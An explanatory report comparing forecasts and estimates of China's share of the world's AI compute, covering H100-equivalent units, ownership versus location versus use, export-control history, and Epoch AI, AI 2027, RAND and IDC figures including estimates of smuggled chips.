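# Forecasts of China's share of global AI compute and of the size of Chinese training runs

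## What is counted as a country's AI compute?

AI compute is the processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI models. American companies design the fastest of these chips, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted their sale to China. Analysts have since tried to forecast how much of the world's AI compute China would have and how large a model its companies could train. Their forecasts are hard to compare, largely because they define a country's AI compute differently. Analysts differ on whether to count the chips that Chinese companies own or the chips in Chinese data centres, and on whether to include all chips ever sold or only a single year's sales.

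### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. The finished package contains one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Beside them are stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which store the model's numbers and supply them to the logic dies. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Chip makers quote speed in petaFLOPs (10^15 FLOPs) per second.

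Companies use the chips for training and inference. To train a model, the chips process a huge body of text and gradually adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference means running the finished model to answer users. The same chip can usually do either, so you can't tell from a national total of compute how much of it went into training.

A large training run also needs a cluster, which is a group of chips that are close together, or at least closely networked, so that they can keep exchanging results. A country with a million chips spread among fifty companies may have no cluster as large as a single foreign laboratory's, so the size of the biggest cluster is worth tracking separately from the national total.

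### The H100-equivalent

AI chips differ so much in speed that counting them is a poor way to measure compute. The research organisation Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make about a quarter as many AI chips as the American company Nvidia in 2026, but with only about a twenty-fifth of the total computing power. Analysts therefore usually convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that would have the same total peak speed.

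A chip's value in H100 equivalents (H100e) is its peak speed divided by the H100's at the same numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. The H100 reaches about 2 petaFLOPs per second on 8-bit numbers. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, reaches 1. One 950DT is therefore about 0.5 H100e, and 100,000 of them are about 50,000 H100e.

The precision has to match because a chip can do more operations per second with shorter numbers. The 950DT does 1 petaFLOP per second with 8-bit numbers and 2 with 4-bit numbers. US export rules account for this with a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits. The 950DT scores 8,000 either way (1,000 × 8 or 2,000 × 4), and the H100 about 16,000. Epoch AI uses TPP to compare Huawei with Nvidia and peak 8-bit speed to count the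 world's chips. The two methods agree for the 950DT but differ slightly for some newer Nvidia chips designed to favour 4-bit work, so two estimates in H100e can differ slightly even when they count the same chips.

### What the unit leaves out

An H100-equivalent measures a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic speed. How close the chip gets to that speed in practice depends on factors the unit does not account for, starting with memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can deliver data to the chip's processing circuits.

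Huawei's 950PR and 950DT, for example, have the same compute die and so the same value in H100e, but the 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes per second in and out of memory and the 950DT moves 4. Huawei aims the 950PR at the stage of inference in which the model processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory. The 950DT suits the stage in which the model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, because the model's parameters have to be read from memory again at every step.

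Nvidia's H20 is the extreme case. Nvidia designed it for China to comply with American export limits, which at the time restricted arithmetic speed. It has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed, but its memory delivers 4 terabytes per second against the H200's 4.8. If a model has to read 40 gigabytes of parameters for each token it writes, the H200's memory allows at most 120 tokens per second and the H20's allows 100, so for a single user the H20 is about 83% as fast. The H20's memory helps less when a company serves many users together, because one read of the parameters then serves all of them and arithmetic becomes the limit again. It helps little in training, where matching the arithmetic of one H200 takes nearly seven H20s. H100e measures arithmetic, so it understates how useful a stock of H20s is for inference.

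A total in H100e also leaves out how well the chips are networked. *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, compares two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100e each. The first has 1.55 million chips, including about 300,000 of the newest, in a few purpose-built data centres. The second has about 7 million chips, nearly all of them older or weaker. Weaker chips have to pass more of their work to one another, and links between chips are slow compared with memory. In a group of eight Nvidia B200 chips, the memory delivers a total of 64 terabytes per second and the network delivers 14.4. The article concludes that the second country could not train frontier models.

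That is probably too strong. In a synchronised training run, slow links mainly leave chips idle, which makes the run longer and more expensive before it affects the quality of the model. Huawei has also worked on this weakness. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend chips with fast links, while Nvidia's comparable rack connects 72. ChinaTalk is more convincing when it points out that Chinese companies compete with one another for chips, so someone would have to gather an unusually large share of the national stock in one place to match the largest American clusters.

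Epoch AI judges that Huawei's chips fall further short of their rated speed than Nvidia's do, because Huawei's programming tools are less mature. Counting in H100-equivalents therefore overvalues China's Ascends, while it undervalues H20s used for inference. Comparisons by price also depend on which specification is used. Taking $40,000 for Nvidia's B300 and a guessed $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT, Epoch AI finds that the B300 gives 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

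Even so, H100e is the best common unit available, and nearly every estimate of national compute uses it or something close to it. Differences of 20 or 30% between two such estimates should be given little weight, but a tenfold difference is too large to dismiss.

### Stock and yearly supply

A country's stock of compute is everything it has accumulated, and its supply, or flow, is what it adds in a year. In most industries, a country's shares of the world's stock and supply are similar, because one year's purchases add little to what is already there. The two shares can differ more for AI chips, because one year's sales can exceed all earlier sales combined. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from early 2026, put the chips sold worldwide up to then at more than 15 million H100e, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100e during 2026.

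Growth at this pace can change a country's share substantially within a year. For example, a hypothetical country might hold 15% of a world stock of 15 million H100e, or 2.25 million. If the world adds 25 million the next year and the country gets 4% of them, or 1 million, its stock grows by 44%, but its share of the world stock falls to about 8% (3.25 million out of 40 million). Comparing the 15% with the 4% would exaggerate the decline, because the first is a share of the total stock and the second is a share of one year's additions.

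Cumulative sales also only approximate the number of chips in use, because some chips sit in warehouses until a building or power connection is ready, and others have broken or been retired.

### Owned, located and used

"China's share" can mean the chips that Chinese companies own, the chips inside China, or the chips that Chinese companies use, wherever they are and whoever owns them. For a company that buys Huawei chips and runs them in its own data centre near Beijing, all three come to the same thing. Often they do not:

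| Case | Owned by a Chinese company | Located in China | Used by a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend chips in a Chinese cloud company's domestic data centre | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| H200s that a Chinese company buys and keeps abroad | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chips of a Malaysian data-centre operator, on rent to a Chinese AI laboratory | No | No | Yes |
| A foreign manufacturer's own AI servers in Shanghai | No | Yes | No |

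James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported an example of the second row: Chinese buyers with American licences may each take up to about 100,000 H200s, but must keep most of them outside the mainland. An estimate of owned compute includes all of those chips, while an estimate of located compute includes only the minority kept in the mainland.

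Ownership is the easiest of the three to estimate because company accounts contain evidence of sales. For its data on global AI chip ownership, Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers from the company's disclosures about China and from reported revenue for the models it made for that market, including the A800, H800 and H20. It assigns every Huawei Ascend chip to Chinese owners because it found no sign of significant sales elsewhere. It does not explicitly model chips smuggled into mainland China. At launch, the underlying sales data covered five vendors, and Huawei was the only Chinese one. Leaving out smuggled chips and other Chinese vendors lowers the estimate of the share China owns.

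A count by location has to include smuggled chips, for which the evidence is court cases, customs records and reporting. The compute that a country's developers use is harder to count, because it depends on rental contracts that neither party publishes. When a Chinese laboratory trains a model on chips rented in Malaysia, a count by ownership credits the compute to the chip owner's country. The right measure of what Chinese developers can build is the share of compute they use, wherever it is, while the share located in China is better for estimating what the country could still run if every foreign supplier cut it off.

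Estimates also differ in their denominator, which can be the world's compute or that of the United States. If the United States holds 75% of the world's compute and China 10%, China has 13% of the American total, and the compute gap (the ratio of US to Chinese compute) is 7.5 to 1. According to ChinaTalk, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, proposed in December 2025 to cap China's total AI compute at 10% of US capacity. To enforce this cap, officials would have had to decide which compute counted as China's. Moolenaar's later bill, the SCALE Act, has no cap on the national total and would instead allow exports of chips with up to 110% of the performance of the best chips that China makes at scale.

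### The size of a training run

A training run has a size of its own, the total number of FLOP that went into it. A rule of thumb gives it from two facts about the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. When the model processes a token, each parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then runs backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, adding another 4. The word "active" is there because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many specialised blocks and send each token through only a few of them.

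Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens thus takes 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s have a combined 8-bit peak of 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. If the run achieves 30% of that peak, a plausible figure for a big cluster, it takes 600,000 seconds, or about a week. It takes about two weeks with 16-bit numbers, at which the H100 is half as fast.

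The same calculation works in reverse, so someone who knows the number of chips, the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed achieved can estimate the FLOP without knowing anything about the model. When both methods are possible, each can be used to check the other.

The formula is most dependable when a model's developer has published both inputs. Many developers publish neither, so the result depends on how accurately they are guessed. For a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters and 40 billion active ones, mistakenly using the total inflates the answer fifteenfold. The formula also omits some of the computation for very long documents, because relating each token to all the earlier ones takes more work as the text gets longer.

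Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for recent models. In this later stage of training, a model writes many attempted answers and learns from the ones that score well. Generating each token takes roughly 2 FLOP per active parameter, not 6, and developers rarely disclose how many attempts there were. The formula also measures only one successful run. It leaves out experiments, abandoned runs and the generation of artificial training data, so it may count only a small part of the compute a laboratory used to develop the model.

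### US export controls since 2022

US rules on what China may buy have changed so often that any estimate of China's compute needs a date. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad rule on 7 October 2022 (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). It covered advanced AI chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections between chips.

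In October 2023 the bureau closed that route by changing the performance thresholds. The new rule took effect on 17 November, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It also required exporters to get a licence to sell controlled chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips were going elsewhere. Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market was the H20.

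According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the US government halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. In May 2025, it also announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January.

The larger loosening came on 15 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of refusal for licences to export the H200 and similar chips to China. Officials now judge these applications case by case. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and, as a new condition, its memory bandwidth is below 6.5 terabytes per second. A seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States. The presumption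 of refusal still applies to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China.

Nvidia exported few H200 chips to China at first, even after it was permitted to. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, telling Congress on 14 July that these exports had so far been "minimal".

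Policy changed direction again on 19 November 2026, when a rule on remote access (Chinese companies' use of chips outside China) took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP of compute, equivalent to only about 750 H100s. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced-chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

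Congress may restrict chip exports further. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) described a November push for at least four chip-export bills, including one that would make companies track advanced processors to prevent smuggling. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed a group of such measures for the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported the next day that one of them would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed the bill, and the H200 remained available to Chinese buyers case by case.

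## What was forecast for China's share of the world's AI compute?

After the United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, analysts first predicted the quality of China's chips and the cost of its training runs. Prominent estimates of its share of the world's AI compute followed in spring 2025. They ranged from 8% to 15%, and the two that extended to 2027 showed little change in China's share. Much of the spread comes from differences in what analysts counted.

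### Expectations from 2022 to 2024

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made one of the earliest predictions in the same month as the controls. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* predicted a growing gap in chip performance but gave no figure for China's share of compute. Exporters now needed a licence for any chip that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The Biden administration meant to keep those thresholds fixed, so the best chip China could buy would stay the same while everyone else's improved. Chinese suppliers could not easily fill the gap. Allen cited an estimate that Nvidia had 95% of AI chip sales in China, and the new rules also restricted Chinese companies' access to American design software, chipmaking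 equipment and components.

Allen also noted that the rules did not cover Chinese-owned companies in third countries such as India. He suggested that Chinese cloud companies could order 10% more chips than they needed for dozens of foreign data centres and smuggle the surplus into China.

A buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them, so a gap in chip performance does not directly determine a country's share of compute. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, September 2023), published by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, called the controls a failure and expected China to have more than 1 million Nvidia chips of at least A100 class by the end of 2024. The A100 is the H100's predecessor and has about a third of its speed. A million chips would equal about 0.3 million H100e if they were all A100s, and 1 million if they were all H800s, which kept the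 H100's arithmetic speed. *AI 2027*, a scenario discussed below, later put the world's stock at the end of 2024 at 8.5 million H100e. On that figure, a million chips would have given China between 4% and 12% of the world's compute from Nvidia alone.

The forecasts for Chinese manufacturing were even bolder. SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, had just produced a phone chip for Huawei on a 7-nanometre process, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had reached in 2018. Patel and his co-authors thought SMIC could easily make 30,000 wafers a month. Even if half the dies were defective, that would yield more than 10 million working dies the size of an H100 each year. They also expected a 5-nanometre chip in 2025 or 2026 if the restrictions didn't change.

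A month later, the US government tightened the restrictions to block exports of A800s and H800s to China. Wafer capacity also turned out to be a poor predictor of how many AI chips were made. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the Epoch AI researchers Blablová and Rahman (2025) cited reports that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and was aiming for 400,000 chips of the 910 series in 2025.

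In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, projected that by 2027 a developer restricted to older, export-compliant chips would pay roughly ten times as much for a training run. He assumed that the US government would leave the thresholds unchanged and enforce them as well as possible. Even then, he expected such a developer to match the leaders' models two to three years later. His main projection is about cost, so the effect on China's compute share would depend on how much more Chinese companies or the state were prepared to spend.

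China's share also depends on how much compute other countries build. In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote that talk in San Francisco had moved within a year from $10 billion clusters to $100 billion and then trillion-dollar ones. If American companies built on that scale, China would have to grow its stock just as fast to keep its share.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

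Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) is the most detailed of these forecasts. It supplements *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems far surpass human researchers by the end of 2027. *Compute Forecast* projects the world's stock of AI compute and divides it first among the companies that own it, then among those that use it.

Dean expected the stock to grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year. Each year, chips would become 1.35 times as fast per unit of area, in line with an earlier trend, and manufacturers would produce 1.65 times as much chip area. He did not think a shortage of wafers would slow this growth, since AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023. He thought the limits were high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, the step that joins logic dies to memory. He expected capacity for each to double every year, but allowed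 for newer designs being harder to make.

On these assumptions, the world would make 11 million H100e in 2025, 25 million in 2026 and 60 million in 2027. The stock would reach 18 million, 40 million and 100 million at the end of those years. More than half of the stock at the end of 2027 would have been made that year, so China's share then would depend mostly on how many chips it obtained in 2027.

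Dean's ownership figure for China covers only its four largest owners, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. He forecast that their share would fall from 9% at the end of 2024 to 8% at the end of 2027, while their holdings would grow tenfold, from about 0.8 million H100e to 8 million. He expected export controls to make chips only slightly harder for them to get, because the United States would continue to enforce the rules poorly. He also expected Chinese factories to make large numbers of chips about three years behind Nvidia's in quality. Other Chinese organisations would smuggle in significant quantities of chips, so China's total share would be well above the four companies' 8%.

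Dean did not work out where the four companies' chips would come from. To finish 2027 with 8 million H100e, they would have to add between 4 and 5 million that year. Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, is worth about 0.76 H100e at 16-bit precision. If the companies bought only this chip, Huawei would have to supply about 6 million of them, roughly fifteen times its reported production target for 2025. Faster Huawei chips would reduce that number, but the forecast would still require either an enormous expansion of Chinese manufacturing or imports on a scale that the controls were meant to prevent.

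To estimate how much compute China uses, Dean adds half of the "rest of the world" category to the four companies' chips. Much of that category's compute was in Malaysia and Singapore, and he thought Chinese companies probably rented it or had it smuggled into China. For 2024, this gives 9% plus half of another 9%, which he rounds to 14%.

For 2027, Dean wrote that Chinese use would stay at around 13% (his summary says 12%). The same rule no longer gives that figure. With the four companies at 8% and the rest of the world at 5%, it gives 10.5%. The missing 2.5 percentage points equal 2.5 million H100e, about twice what Dean thought all Chinese users had in 2024. Smuggling by smaller Chinese companies could explain the gap, but he gave no separate estimate of it. The steady 13% is therefore a judgement that China would keep pace. Dean also assumed that China would pool most of this compute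 in one national project, which would change what China could train but not its share.

Dean's definition of AI compute is also narrower than some others. It includes only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000, about a quarter of the H100's. The H20's TPP is about 2,400, so a strict reading excludes the main chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China in 2024. But a million H20s come to only about 150,000 H100e, less than 2% of his figure for the world stock that year.

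### Why other estimates gave China 12% or 15%

*Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's follow-up post to *AI 2027*, gave China a larger share. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and it forecast that these shares would stay about the same through 2027. The post did not specify whether it assigned chips to countries by ownership, location or use.

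Dean's figures differ widely depending on whether he counts ownership or use. At the end of 2024, his four Chinese companies owned 9% of the world's compute, American companies owned 82%, and the rest of the world owned 9%. The American share was about nine times that of the four Chinese companies. When he counts use, he adds the chips that Chinese companies rent or smuggle from elsewhere to China's share, and subtracts the chips that American cloud companies rent to foreign customers from the American share. American users then have 68% and Chinese users 14%, a ratio of about 5 to 1. The 75% and 15% in the later post have the same ratio, so they are probably rounded figures for use.

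The AI Futures Project defended its constant 15% share with two figures on spending. According to public reports, Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and the group tentatively estimated that the controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. That increase is far below Scharre's tenfold cost penalty for 2027, which assumed near-perfect enforcement.

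The two figures imply a slight decline. If American companies spend four times as much and pay the price that Chinese companies would pay without controls, they buy 4 × 1.6, or 6.4, times as much compute. The existing American stock was only 5 times as large as the Chinese one. If the 6.4 to 1 ratio applied to all the compute added worldwide through the end of 2027, on Dean's growth path, and other countries kept their 10% share, China's share would fall from 15% to about 12%. The inputs are too rough for a difference of three percentage points to mean much, but they support a share somewhat below 15% better than a constant one.

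The group also reported that its national breakdown agreed with that of a data set of more than 500 AI supercomputers, apparently the one in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers 2019 to 2025. This is only a partial check on a country's total, because a list of large systems leaves out chips in smaller installations.

Lennart Heim, who led the compute team at the American policy research institute RAND, wrote in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (April 2025) that the United States had roughly ten times as much compute capacity as China. The chart in RAND's reprint of the article, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), shows 77% for the United States and 12% for China, a ratio of only 6.4. If the United States had 77%, a tenfold lead would leave China with less than 8%.

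Heim gave no date or source for the chart. The two numbers would be consistent if the tenfold figure measured ownership and the chart measured use, as Dean's two ratios do, but "roughly 10 times" may also be imprecise. Heim focused mainly on how widely each country could deploy AI and did not forecast China's share for later years, but he thought the controls might hurt more as training runs needed larger clusters.

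| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, end of 2024 | Owned (four companies for China) | 82% | 9% | 9.1 |
| Dean, end of 2027 | Owned (four companies for China) | 87% | 8% | 10.9 |
| Dean, end of 2024 | Used | 68% | 14% | 4.9 |
| Dean, end of 2027 | Used | about 76% | 13% | 5.8 |
| AI Futures Project, 2024 to 2027 | Not stated | 75% | 15% | 5.0 |
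| RAND chart, published 2025 | Not stated | 77% | 12% | 6.4 |

The US figures for Dean's forecast are what remains after subtracting China and the rest of the world. By either of his counts, the compute gap between the United States and China widens somewhat by 2027 because the United States gains share from other countries while China's share hardly changes.

Heim's article also shows how much the date of a count can matter. He reported that Huawei had breached the controls by obtaining about 3 million dies from TSMC through a Chinese proxy company, and that these were equivalent to about 1 million H100e. Blablová and Rahman gave a lower figure, more than 2 million dies. Heim's 1 million H100e is close to Dean's total of about 1.2 million for all Chinese users at the end of 2024.

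A die can't be used until Huawei has packaged it with memory, though, and the 200,000 chips that Huawei reportedly made in 2024 amount to only about 76,000 H100e. Counting dies on delivery therefore gives a much higher total for China in 2024 than counting finished chips.

### The case that China was underrated

Many readers of *AI 2027* thought it underestimated China. Huawei strengthened their case a week after the scenario came out, when it announced its 384-chip CloudMatrix system. Large reasoning models, which work through problems at length before answering, run fastest on big groups of tightly linked chips, and few companies other than Nvidia and Google had built such systems. Critics also complained that Dean had ignored China when he modelled chip production. He based his model on TSMC and SK Hynix, the South Korean company that led the HBM market, and made no separate estimate for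 Chinese factories.

The AI Futures Project replied that CloudMatrix needed about twice the wafer and memory area of Nvidia's equivalent for the same performance, and so might cost about twice as much to make. Huawei had built it with Taiwanese wafers and South Korean memory. If Huawei had to use wafers from SMIC and memory from CXMT, both Chinese companies, the cost disadvantage could grow. The group expected China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the United States continued to enforce its export controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforced them well.

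This is a good answer on cost, but it doesn't address the complaint about production. Without an estimate of how many chips Chinese factories could make, it is hard to see why China's share should hold steady rather than rise or fall. A proper estimate could just as easily have shown that 13% was too high, though the critics assumed it would favour China.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was the most prominent person to argue that China was catching up, saying that "China is right behind us". He had a commercial interest in the matter, as he was lobbying President Trump to allow exports to China and warned that Nvidia stood to lose $5.5 billion. Blablová and Rahman partly agreed with him. By their figures, the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but three times as fast in 2025, and the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips was growing by 24% a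 year, compared with 13% for others.

They thought the main problem was quantity. Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, compared with Huawei's 200,000. SMIC's reported yields were below 50%, while TSMC's were 90%. Chinese developers had trained over 90% of their language models since 2017 on Western hardware.

Huawei supplied a fifth as many chips as Nvidia but probably about half as much computing power. An Ascend 910B is worth about 0.38 H100e and an H20 only 0.15. If nearly all of Nvidia's million chips were H20s, which is likely because the H800 was no longer on legal sale, they came to 150,000 H100e against Huawei's 76,000. Together, the two companies provided less than 5% of the 5 million H100e that Dean thought the world made in 2024. Blablová and Rahman expected China to remain at least one hardware generation behind and at a substantial disadvantage in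 scaling up AI for the rest of the decade, unless the controls eroded or China solved several manufacturing problems in record time.

What looks like the most optimistic forecast for China comes from the market research firm IDC's *中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告* (2025), an assessment of the country's AI computing power. IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur released it on 14 February 2025, according to aifun.cc's *China Artificial Intelligence Computing Power Development Assessment Report 2025*. IDC estimated China's capacity at 725 exaFLOPs per second in 2024 (an exaFLOP is 1,000 petaFLOPs), based on its tracking of server sales in the country and the 16-bit speed of the chips inside. It forecast 1,037 for 2025 and 2,782 for 2028. It also raised its forecast for annual growth between 2023 and 2028 from 33.9% to 46.2%.

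At 16-bit precision, 1,000 exaFLOPs per second is about 1 million H100e. In those units, IDC's forecast is far below the one that critics accused of underrating China:

| End of year | World stock (Dean) | Used by China (Dean) | Capacity in China (IDC) | IDC figure as a share of Dean's world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 1.2 million | 0.7 million | 8.5% |
| 2025 | 18 million | 2.3 million | 1.0 million | 5.8% |
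| 2026 | 40 million | 5.2 million | 1.5 million | 3.7% |
| 2027 | 100 million | 13 million | 2.0 million | 2.0% |

The two forecasts differ partly because IDC's figures are for China itself, while Dean's also include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A bigger reason is that IDC expected China's capacity to grow by about 40% a year after 2025, while in Dean's forecast the world's stock more than doubles each year. The 5.8% for 2025 is close to the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of that year, although the two figures cover different chips.

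Official Chinese figures suggest that IDC's growth forecast was too low. Henan Provincial Government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) quotes a deputy industry minister's figure of 788 exaFLOPs per second for June 2025. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives 1,590 for the end of 2025, from a National Data Administration report. The later figure is about 50% higher than IDC had forecast, but the industry ministry, the National Data Administration and IDC may count compute differently.

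IDC's spending forecasts are much more favourable to China than its compute forecasts. The firm expected the Chinese market for AI servers to grow from $19 billion in 2024 to $55.2 billion in 2028, and the world market from $125.1 billion to $222.7 billion. China's share of the world's spending would therefore rise from 15% to 25%. This rise depends on the world market growing by only about 12% a year after 2025, when IDC expected it to reach $158.7 billion. Dean's projections for Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI add up to $213 billion of spending on AI servers in 2025, more than IDC had forecast for the whole world.

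## How much AI compute does China have?

Based on estimates that researchers published in 2026, the chips that Chinese companies had openly bought made up 5% to 6% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Including smuggled chips and the output of China's smaller chip designers raises the share to 9% or 10%, and adding chips rented abroad raises it to about 14%. Company accounts support the lowest figure fairly well. Rented chips are the largest single category and have the least evidence.

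### Chips bought openly

In data launched in April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, less than any one of the top American cloud companies, and that their share had been falling. Google owned the most, with about 5 million H100 equivalents. That was roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch took estimates of how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold, and divided them among the buyers using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own research on large data centres.

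This count excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The documentation, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), also warns that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published the same month, breaks down China's holdings by chip. Its author, Aqib Zakaria, took most of the numbers from Epoch AI's sales estimates.

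| Chip | Sold to China | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 2022 to 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 2022 to 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | Until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | Various | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | Since early 2024 | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Since early 2024 | 650,000 | 499,000 |

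These 3.2 million chips are equivalent to 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8% of a world stock of 20 million. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's "just over 5%", but the world total is a round number, and the share would be 5.3% if the stock were 22 million. The A100 count is the least reliable, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and Zakaria had to guess how many went to China.

Huawei now accounts for 60% of China's total AI compute. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's main source of AI compute during 2025, at least in rated speed, because official Nvidia exports to China stopped after the United States restricted the H20 chip.

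Epoch AI's ownership data leave out other Chinese AI chip designers, of which ChinaTalk counts nine. The largest, Alibaba's T-Head, has sold about 470,000 chips. Each is worth about 0.15 H100e, the same as an H20, for a total of 70,500 H100e. Cambricon adds 44,000, and the other seven add about 89,000. The nine total 204,000 H100e, which brings Chinese production to 904,000 and China's total to 1.37 million. Counts for several of the smaller companies stop in June 2025, so the true year-end figure is probably somewhat higher.

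### Why the same data give 11.5% in gigawatts

The compute forecast for *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's place in AI development, puts China's share of the world's compute at 11.5%, citing Epoch AI's ownership data. This share is based on the electric power the chips need. According to a footnote, the same data give a share of about 5% in H100 equivalents (H100e), because Chinese hardware does less arithmetic per watt.

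If China has 5% of the arithmetic and 11.5% of the power, its chips need about 2.5 times as much power per H100e as everyone else's. Huawei's chips are part of the reason, but so is the H20, because Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed much more than its power consumption. An H20 is rated at 400 watts and provides 0.15 H100e, so H20s need about 2,700 watts to do the arithmetic that an H100 does with 700. China's 1.5 million H20s need about 600 megawatts, enough to run more than 850,000 H100s, but they provide only 224,000 H100e.

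Gigawatts are a misleading measure of how much China can compute. *Europe 2031* uses them partly because they are a sensible unit for planning power grids. The 11.5% figure happens to fall between the estimates that include smuggled and rented chips, but it excludes both, so it doesn't support those estimates.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines an estimate of the chips leaving legitimate supply chains with an estimate of those reaching buyers in China.

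The diversion half starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and press investigations, that cover about 157,000 chips (282,000 H100e). Two cases make up nearly 90% of the computing power. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100e. In the other, which involves the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of its chips (111,000 H100e) in an audit.

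Epoch AI then makes three adjustments:

- It allows for diverted chips that never reached China. For Supermicro it assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers arrived, and for Megaspeed the lower limit is zero.
- It assumes that about 80% of what remains is accurate, since most of the allegations are unproven.
- It divides by the share of smuggling that reporters and investigators detect, for which it uses a median of 25%.

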